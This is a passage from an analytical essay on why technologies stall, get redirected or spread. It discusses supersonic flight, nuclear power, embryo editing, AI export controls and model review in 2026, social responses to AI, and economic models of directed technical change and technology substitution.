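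Manufacturers turned to cheaper seats and lower fuel use, and jets today fly about as fast as those of the 1960s. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. If airlines still don't buy supersonic aircraft after the repeal, cost will be a better explanation than the ban for why airliners did not get faster.

### Nuclear power

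The reasons nuclear power slowed are harder to separate, because opposition and regulation often show up in the accounts as cost. Suppose a reactor needs $5 billion of work, spread evenly over the construction period, and the builder borrows at 10% a year. The total cost with interest is about $6.4 billion if construction takes five years and $9.3 billion if it takes twelve. A lawsuit or a change in safety rules that causes such a delay can thus raise the cost by almost half through interest alone.

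In the United States, nuclear power began to decline before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but after 1973 it grew less than half as fast. Utilities no longer needed all the plants they had planned, and interest rates and other costs were rising. Utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident deepened the decline by leading to stricter rules and more opposition.

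Austria is a purer case of public opposition. In November 1978 its voters rejected the opening of a finished reactor at Zwentendorf by 50.5% to 49.5%, and the plant never ran, though the country had already paid for it. France had large protests too, but its central government and state-owned utility kept building reactors to standardized designs, and nuclear power came to supply most of the country's electricity.

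Lock-in may have affected which type of reactor became standard. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that reactors cooled by ordinary water won because the US Navy had developed them for submarines, which gave them a long lead when utilities began to buy, although experts considered other designs better. This would fit Arthur's model, but nobody can say how much cheaper another type would have become. Britain's gas-cooled reactors also suffered long delays and cost overruns. Nuclear plants worldwide generate about as much electricity as they did twenty years ago, but their share of the total has fallen from over 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. Coal, gas and, more recently, wind and solar power met the growth in demand.

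### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. It comes closer than Concorde or nuclear power to being a clear case of people declining something cheap and useful. Chinese scientists first reported editing human embryos with the tool CRISPR in 2015. Fertility clinics already had most of the other equipment, so cost was not the obstacle. Dozens of countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

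In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Professional opposition and the law both helped prevent a rush of imitators. There was also less reason to edit embryos than it might seem, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have embryos screened instead, and editing can still cause unintended changes to DNA. The restraint may not last, as American start-ups began raising money for embryo editing in 2025.

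### Delay and redirection in 2026

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Export controls limit who may use a model, but they do not stop its developer from training the next one.

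Even a complete halt of that length would have shifted the trend to later dates without changing its rate or what it improves, so it would have been a delay rather than a redirection. The table is based on the assumption that AI time horizons would otherwise double every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure.

| Intervention | Growth in the horizon over two years | Time lost after two years | Time lost after four years |
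|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102-fold | None | None |
| All progress stops once for 19 days | 90-fold | 19 days | 19 days |
| Doubling takes 10% longer from then on | 67-fold | 2.2 months | 4.4 months |

A small lasting change therefore matters more than a dramatic short one. Here the lasting change may be the review system that the episode left behind. An executive order in June asked companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but according to Lawfare's analysis, the system amounts to licensing in practice. A review of fixed length only delays each release. The system would redirect development if companies came to expect refusals for certain abilities, such as hacking, and trained their models differently.

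### Jedlička's social singularity

Jedlička wants forecasts to include responses like these. He criticises recent scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI for including only feedback loops that reinforce the loss, as if nobody would notice and push back. He proposes five groups of social mechanisms, most of which can work in either direction.

| Mechanism | How it could strengthen AI development | How it could weaken it |
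|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People think advanced AI is inevitable and invest in it | People see it as a threat and demand limits |
| Mobilisation | Workers and firms that depend on AI defend it | Displaced workers strike, protest or sabotage training data |
| Path dependence | Openly released models create users and products that are hard to reverse | Early rules shape how later models behave |
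| Differences between countries | Rival governments fund their own AI | Some governments restrict its use |
| Personal relationships | Users become attached to AI companions | People who feel controlled by AI resist it |

His "social singularity" is a sharp break in society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is near. People act on that expectation strongly enough to redirect the development, use or regulation of AI. Such a break could even prevent the technological singularity, which would make the forecast self-defeating.

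Britain provided a mild example in November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). He warned that a tipping point might be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. A head of government was making policy in anticipation of the event that Good and Vinge had described. His call falls well short of a social singularity, since it has not yet changed what any company builds.

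Jedlička's historical evidence is mixed. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived, and mechanisation continued. American screenwriters had more success in 2023, when their strike won rules on how studios may use AI. The rules redirected the use of AI in one industry but did not slow its development.

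The bigger weakness is that Jedlička does not say under what conditions one of his mechanisms would outweigh the others. His theory allows for people embracing AI, resisting it, or doing both in different countries, so it fits almost any outcome. He acknowledges that it is not a complete predictive model and leaves later research to specify those conditions.

### Competition between societies

Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, agrees that technology only opens the door, but says that military and economic competition "forces us through". He said this in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, but had developed the argument as an academic, years before he joined an AI company.

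Each society can decide whether to adopt a technology. But if one society adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources, territory or independence to the first. After enough time, most of the surviving societies use the technology, even if many people in them never wanted it. Competition can also spread a technology before anyone attacks, because leaders who foresee the danger adopt it early.

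Dafoe thinks this explains why scholars disagree. Those who study particular inventions see people arguing and choosing, because wars and bankruptcies are rare in daily life, while those who study centuries see the same broad changes in many places. Both can be right at their own scale. He also suspects most claims about path dependence are exaggerated. For instance, the main ideas for training neural networks existed long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive, and somebody was likely to try them once it became cheap.

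His main example is Japan. After 1600 its rulers restricted firearms, and in his account the country lost the technology for about two hundred years. Historians have since found that villagers kept many guns, so "lost" is too strong, but Japan did fall far behind in weapons. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn Western industry as fast as it could.

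In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt foreign technology faster when international competition is stronger, because leaders want to avoid attack or coercion. But this pressure can harm a society that refuses a technology without making that society able to adopt it. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, compare Japan with Qing China, which also faced Western threats but failed to modernise its state.

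Dafoe's argument holds when several conditions are met at once:

- **The technology gives adopters an advantage over others.** Supersonic fighters have been standard in major air forces since the 1950s, while supersonic airliners disappeared. A country without Concorde lost nothing to its rivals.
- **Nothing else gives the same advantage.** Austria could do without nuclear power because it had rivers and could buy fuel and electricity. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, at little risk, because it had nuclear ones.
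- **Rivals can reach the society that refuses.** Japan's seas protected it for two centuries, which a country on the Asian steppe could not have expected.
- **At least one capable rival goes ahead.** If every society able to develop a technology refuses it, nobody gains an advantage. Such agreements are fragile if cheating is hard to detect. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme.

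Advanced AI probably meets the first two conditions, since it already helps with hacking, weapons and research, and extra human researchers are a poor substitute for it. Large countries can compete across any ocean through trade and cyberattacks. The most plausible way to escape the selection is therefore an agreement among the few countries that can build the strongest systems, but each would need to verify that the others were complying.

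The more a technology adds to growth, the faster a country that refuses it falls behind. If adopting it adds one percentage point to a country's yearly growth, that country's economy takes about 70 years to double relative to that of a similar country that refuses. If it adds ten points, the doubling takes about seven years. Refusal would therefore last longest for a technology with modest benefits and shortest for AI that greatly accelerated research.

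Dafoe's argument is about where societies end up, but Kurzweil's forecast also depends on when they get there. Japan's rulers could not keep industrial weapons out forever, but they kept them out for longer than electronics has existed. If governments held AI back for twenty years, a forecast of a singularity in 2045 would be wrong even if every country eventually adopted AI.

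## Models in which society and technology develop together

Kremer's model represents a society by its population, and Jones's by its number of researchers. Neither model includes changes in government policy or in what customers want. Several theorists have tried to add such changes, some with equations that they test on patent records and others almost entirely in words.

### Where innovators choose to work

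Inventors consider who will pay for an improvement as well as how easy it is to make. In *Directed Technical Change*, Daron Acemoglu (2002) presents a theory in which two forces shape their choice of what to improve. The price effect draws them towards technologies that use scarce inputs, because goods made with those inputs sell for more. The market-size effect draws them towards technologies that use abundant inputs, because more people will buy the improvement.

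Whether the price effect or the market size effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. If σ is low, buyers cannot easily replace the scarce input, so its price rises sharply and the price effect is stronger. The market size effect is stronger when σ is high, because buyers switch to the abundant input. Acemoglu uses this to explain why the technology of recent decades favoured skilled workers. As more people got degrees, the market for tools that graduates use grew, so graduates' wages could rise even though there were more of them.

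Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, apply the theory to pollution. An economy makes its output from a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar and coal power. A fixed number of scientists choose each period which of the two to work on. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine by a fixed percentage and holds a patent on it for one period. The profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

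price effect × market-size effect × productivity effect

The third term appears because scientists build on existing machines, and a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than one to a bad machine. Prices and market sizes themselves depend on how advanced each technology is. If success is equally likely in both fields, and leaving out a small correction, the three effects combine into

(A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(σ − 1))

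A_c and A_d are the levels of clean and dirty technology, and α is the share of machines in production, which is assumed here to be one third. If σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the field that is ahead attracts the research and gets further ahead. If σ is below 1, research goes to the field that lags.

Suppose σ is 4, which makes the exponent 2, and clean technology is half as advanced as dirty. Clean research then earns a quarter as much, so a government has to raise its profits fourfold to attract scientists. Once they move, clean technology improves by, say, 2% a year while dirty technology stands still, and catches up after 35 years. The subsidy can then stop, because clean research pays better even without it. If the government waits ten years, dirty technology pulls further ahead, so the subsidy has to start at nearly sixfold and last 45 years.

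| Elasticity of substitution (α = 1/3) | Where research goes without policy, if dirty technology starts well ahead | What prevents environmental collapse in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Clean until it catches up, then both | Only an end to long-run growth |
| 1 to 1.5 | Dirty | Permanent policy |
| 1.5 or more | Dirty | A temporary subsidy, if the environment is still in good enough condition |

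In the middle row, a temporary subsidy moves research toward clean technology, but better clean technology makes the whole economy richer, so it uses more of the dirty input too. Acemoglu and colleagues think the last row fits energy best, provided that people can store and transport renewable power efficiently. Batteries and power lines therefore help to determine σ, which the model treats as a constant.

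The same theory can produce balance between types of research instead of lock-in. In *Green Innovation and Climate Policies*, Hémous (2024) describes a version in which scientists work either on saving energy or on making labour and capital more productive. Energy and the other inputs are poor substitutes, so σ is below 1. An oil shock makes energy-saving research more profitable, and in the long run the two kinds of research keep pace. This fits the evidence that buyers hardly cut their energy use in the short run after a price rise, yet energy's share of costs stays roughly constant over decades.

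### Patents and fuel prices

Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that American air conditioners became cheaper while energy prices were stable and became more efficient after oil prices rose. Economists already knew this when the theory appeared, so it cannot count as a test of the model. Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues (2016) provided a fairer test in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, which compared car makers' patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles with their patents on combustion engines.

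Car makers sell in different countries, so fuel prices affect them differently even in the same year. The researchers gave each firm its own fuel price, an average over 25 countries weighted by each country's importance to the firm. They then used patents from 1978 to 2005 to compare firms that faced different prices in the same year. Comparing years alone would have shown little about the effect of fuel prices, because much else changed at the same time.

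Firms that faced higher fuel prices shifted towards clean patents. According to Hémous, a 10% higher price was associated with about 8% fewer patents on engine improvements that did nothing for fuel economy, while patents on more economical engines hardly changed. Firms that already had more clean patents, or had inventors in countries with many, went on to produce more. The theory predicts both results, although two of the economists who built the model also worked on the test.

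Hémous reports that the European carbon market raised green innovation by about 10% among the firms it covered, compared with similar firms outside it. Prices can also push research away from green technology. The American shale boom lowered the price of gas, and gas replaced coal, which pollutes more. But in a model that Hémous and three colleagues fitted to the American electricity sector, a sudden improvement in gas technology also drew research away from green power.

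The theory's boldest prediction is that clean research will continue after the subsidy ends. Nobody has really tested this, because no large economy has pushed clean technology ahead and then withdrawn its support. Governments also act separately, and in another of Hémous's models, when only a rich region taxes carbon, dirty industry moves to a poorer region and research follows it, which can raise world emissions.

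The model has a wider gap because it includes only two fields. Electric cars made up about a fifth of new cars sold in 2024, and they run on lithium-ion batteries that companies first developed for camcorders and phones. Neither fuel prices nor car makers' earlier patents account for the development of those batteries.

The theory mainly explains the direction of technological change, not its speed. The number of scientists, their chance of success and the size of each improvement are all fixed from the start. Growth slows while clean technology catches up and then returns to a constant rate, so the model can't produce a singularity under any government policy.

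### How one technology replaces another

In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric proposed a formula for substitution, the replacement of one technology by another. If f is the new technology's share of the market, then

f / (1 − f) = e^(b(t − t₀))

where t₀ is the year in which the share reaches one half and b sets the speed. The left side is the ratio of new to old, and it grows by the same percentage every year. At 20% a year, a technology takes 12 years to go from 10% to 50% of the market and another 12 to reach 90%. Fisher and Pry found that 17 substitutions, including margarine for butter and synthetic for natural fibres, followed the formula closely.

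They also assumed that a technology that has won a few per cent of the market will go on to take all of it. That has proved false for nuclear power, whose share of the world's electricity has fallen by nearly half since the 1990s. In 1979 Cesare Marchetti and Nebojša Nakićenović fitted similar curves to the world's energy sources. Those curves projected that coal would have shrunk to a small share by now, but in the 2010s it still supplied more than a quarter of the world's commercial energy.

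Jean-François Mercure, who models energy transitions, has since derived the curve from what investors do. Equipment wears out, and its owners must replace it. They differ in location, credit and taste, so a fraction F of them find the new technology the better buy. They mostly choose between things that they have seen in use and that factories can supply, so the number of switches depends on the shares of both technologies. Reduced to two technologies, the result is

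df/dt = k · (2F − 1) · f · (1 − f)

The turnover rate k is high when equipment wears out soon and producers can expand quickly. As long as F stays constant, the model gives exactly the Fisher–Pry curve, with b = k(2F − 1).

| Turnover rate (k) | Investors who prefer the new technology (F) | Change in market share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | From 10% to 90% in 18 years |
| 0.1 | 90% | From 10% to 90% in 55 years |
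| 0.3 | 60% | From 10% to 90% in 73 years |
| 0.3 | 50% | None |
| 0.3 | 30% | From 90% to 10% in 37 years |

Mercure's full models cover many technologies and let F change as prices fall with experience or as governments tax and subsidise. A technology can therefore stop spreading or decline, which the original formula did not allow. In 2023 Femke Nijsse, Mercure and others used this approach to forecast that solar power would become the world's dominant source of electricity even if governments adopted no new climate policies.

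That forecast could fail, but it is too recent to have been tested. The modellers also adjust the cost figures, to allow for preferences they can't measure, until the simulated shares continue their recent trend. Accuracy in the first few years would therefore be weak evidence for the mechanism. The model takes policies and the list of technologies as given. It also can't produce inventions, because if f is zero, it stays at zero.

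### Niches and established regimes

The Dutch researcher Frank Geels starts by asking how a new technology gains its first few per cent of the market. His multi-level perspective, published in 2002, distinguishes three levels. A regime is an established technology together with the firms, rules, skills and habits around it. Niches are protected places where people use an immature alternative despite its faults. The landscape consists of outside pressures, such as wars, migration or oil prices, that nobody in the industry controls. A transition happens when these pressures weaken a regime while a niche technology is ready to replace it.

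Geels developed this model by studying the change from sail to steam. Early steamships burned so much coal that they had little room for cargo, but they were useful as harbour tugs and river boats. From 1838 the British government paid steamers to carry mail across the Atlantic. Mass emigration from Europe then increased demand for passages, engines became more economical, and in 1869 the Suez Canal opened a route that suited steam much better than sail.

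To make the theory more exact, in 2007 Geels and Johan Schot listed signs that a niche technology is ready. The signs are that its design has settled, powerful organisations back it, its price and performance are improving, and it has over 5% of the market. If outside pressure arrives before the technology is ready, they expect the old regime to adapt and survive.

This claim could be wrong in a given case, but applying it takes a lot of judgment. By about 1980 nuclear power had a settled design, powerful backers and more than 5% of the world's electricity, but its costs were rising, so analysts could disagree about whether it was ready. Researchers have used the perspective to study many transitions besides shipping, nearly always after the event, and they often chose cases because a transition had happened. I know of no forecast made with it that named a technology and a period and was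 later checked.

### Revolutions and finance

Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan-British scholar, gives finance a much larger role. In a 2002 book, she divided industrial history into five technological revolutions and dated each from an event that showed investors what had become possible.

| Revolution | Opening event | Year | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised cotton and canals | Arkwright's mill at Cromford | 1771 | – |
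| Steam and railways | Trials of the locomotive *Rocket* | 1829 | 58 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh | 1875 | 46 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T | 1908 | 33 |
| Information technology | Intel's microprocessor | 1971 | 63 |

Each technological revolution follows the same sequence. When the old industries mature and their profits fall, investors with idle money look for something new. They put so much into the new technology that more is built than anyone needs, and a bubble forms and bursts. Governments then reform the rules, and if they do it well, a golden age follows in which the technology spreads through the whole economy. When that technology matures, the sequence begins again.

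This explains better than Kurzweil's account why people search for a successor when a method reaches its limits, but it no more guarantees that they will find one. It also doesn't support his claim of acceleration, since the most recent gap between revolutions is the longest. If the next gap fell within the range of those on the list, the sixth revolution would start between 2004 and 2034.

Only the years since 2002 can test Perez's theory on events she did not use to build it. She had placed the turning point at the crash of internet shares in 2000, so a golden age should have been possible soon afterwards. Instead, American productivity growth slowed in the middle of the decade, and a worse crash came in 2008. Perez interpreted the two crashes as parts of one long turning point. She may be right, but the golden age depends on suitable reforms and nobody has said how to measure those, so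 its absence can't refute the theory. It is also unclear where AI belongs. In 2024 Perez argued that it is a stage of the information revolution and not the start of a sixth revolution.

### Doing more with less

Heylighen doubts that history has regular waves. Innovations can start before earlier ones have finished spreading, and some spread much faster than others. Mobile phones and the World Wide Web appeared at about the same time, but phones spread faster in most of the world because they were cheaper and easier to learn. He expects any cycles to get shorter and shallower as change speeds up.

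Heylighen's own theory rests on selection, like Dafoe's, but applies it to methods of every kind. Methods that achieve more with the same resources tend to spread. The savings also leave more time and money for research, which leads to further gains in efficiency. Heylighen's best example is communication. A courier on horseback who took a month to deliver a letter carried about 0.03 bits per second, and the fastest cables of the 2000s carried billions. That is a hundred-billion-fold gain in about two hundred years, or a doubling every five and a half years.

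As people's actions reach further, people get in one another's way more often. Rules such as traffic lights reduce these conflicts, and Heylighen argues that such rules can arise without a plan. When an animal crosses a field, it flattens the grass, and others take the easier route until a path forms. Wikipedia's editors similarly improve one another's text without meeting. Biologists call this stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Heylighen expects acceleration because a better shared medium spreads improvements faster, and some of those improvements are to the medium itself. He accepts that savings of matter and energy are limited but sees no clear limit to better coordination.

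The theory assumes that there is competition and that efficiency usually wins, but it is hard to say beforehand what counts as efficient. Heylighen lists faster travel among his examples and mentions supersonic planes that could circle the world in less than a day, but Concorde had already stopped flying when he wrote. Its heavy fuel use could explain its failure as selection for efficiency. But if speed decides the outcome in one case and fuel in another, and we learn which only afterwards, the theory fits every result. Heylighen also expected the internet to acquire institutions that reduce conflict and confusion, but he gave no measure of either, so nobody can check this prediction. He puts little weight on his one number, the singularity date of 2040.

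### Three worlds

Fisher and Severini classify such expectations by comparing the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, which they define as obstacles that hold back further progress until somebody finds a way past them. Progress creates both, and both become more demanding as technology gets more complex. The result is stagnation if bottlenecks outgrow innovations, and a steady state if the two keep pace. If innovations outgrow bottlenecks, each innovation makes the next easier, and the world heads for a singularity.

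These cases resemble growth with φ below, equal to and above 1 when research effort is constant. But φ can be estimated, with difficulty, from research spending and results, whereas bottlenecks and innovations have no common unit. Fisher and Severini treat the worlds as ideal types that may follow one another, so any record of growth fits one of them or a mixture. The scheme therefore makes no testable predictions, but it is useful for showing what an optimist and a sceptic disagree about.

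Fisher and Severini's model could be developed further if someone measured its bottlenecks. They cite research on the American economy which suggests that slow innovation in one industry holds back the industries that depend on it. Data on how unevenly industries improve might stand in for the model's bottlenecks (B), at least within one economy.

### Rates without institutions

Only the theories that hold institutions fixed give rates, mainly because those that include institutions have too few cases to estimate them. The study of car patents could compare many firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year and had much else in common. Perez has only five revolutions, which differ in their wars, governments and much else, so no method can extract a reliable rate from them.

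In Pueyo's model of energy use, efficiency improves partly with cumulative production, as in Wright's law, and partly with time. A reform that makes prices reflect energy use enters as a single event at the start, and it can cut energy use at once. But if production grows by 3% a year, the learning exponent is 0.32 and time adds another 1% a year to efficiency, the effect of the reform fades and energy use ends up growing by about 1% a year. Pueyo also argues that people and institutions can react only so fast to accelerating innovation. That limit may matter more than anything in the equations, but Pueyo describes it only in words.

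Mathematical models can also include institutions. In 2023 the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson published a model in which people's environmental values, clean technology and election results all affect one another. As more people adopt green values, the market for clean goods grows and attracts innovators. Their work makes green values easier to live by. Because no government can bind the next one, a transition that would leave people better off may never happen. The main result concerns which path a society takes, and it gives no dates.

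Geels and two colleagues proposed a looser combination in 2016, in which modellers calculate a path and historians judge whether a society would plausibly follow it. In Mercure's equation, for example, if the turnover rate is 0.3 and 90% of investors prefer a technology with 10% of the market, its share grows to 55% after ten years and 93% after twenty. If a new government ends the subsidies in the tenth year and the proportion of investors who prefer the technology drops to 40%, its market share falls to 40% by the twentieth year. The equation can calculate the market share in either case, but the modeller has to specify whether the government changes.
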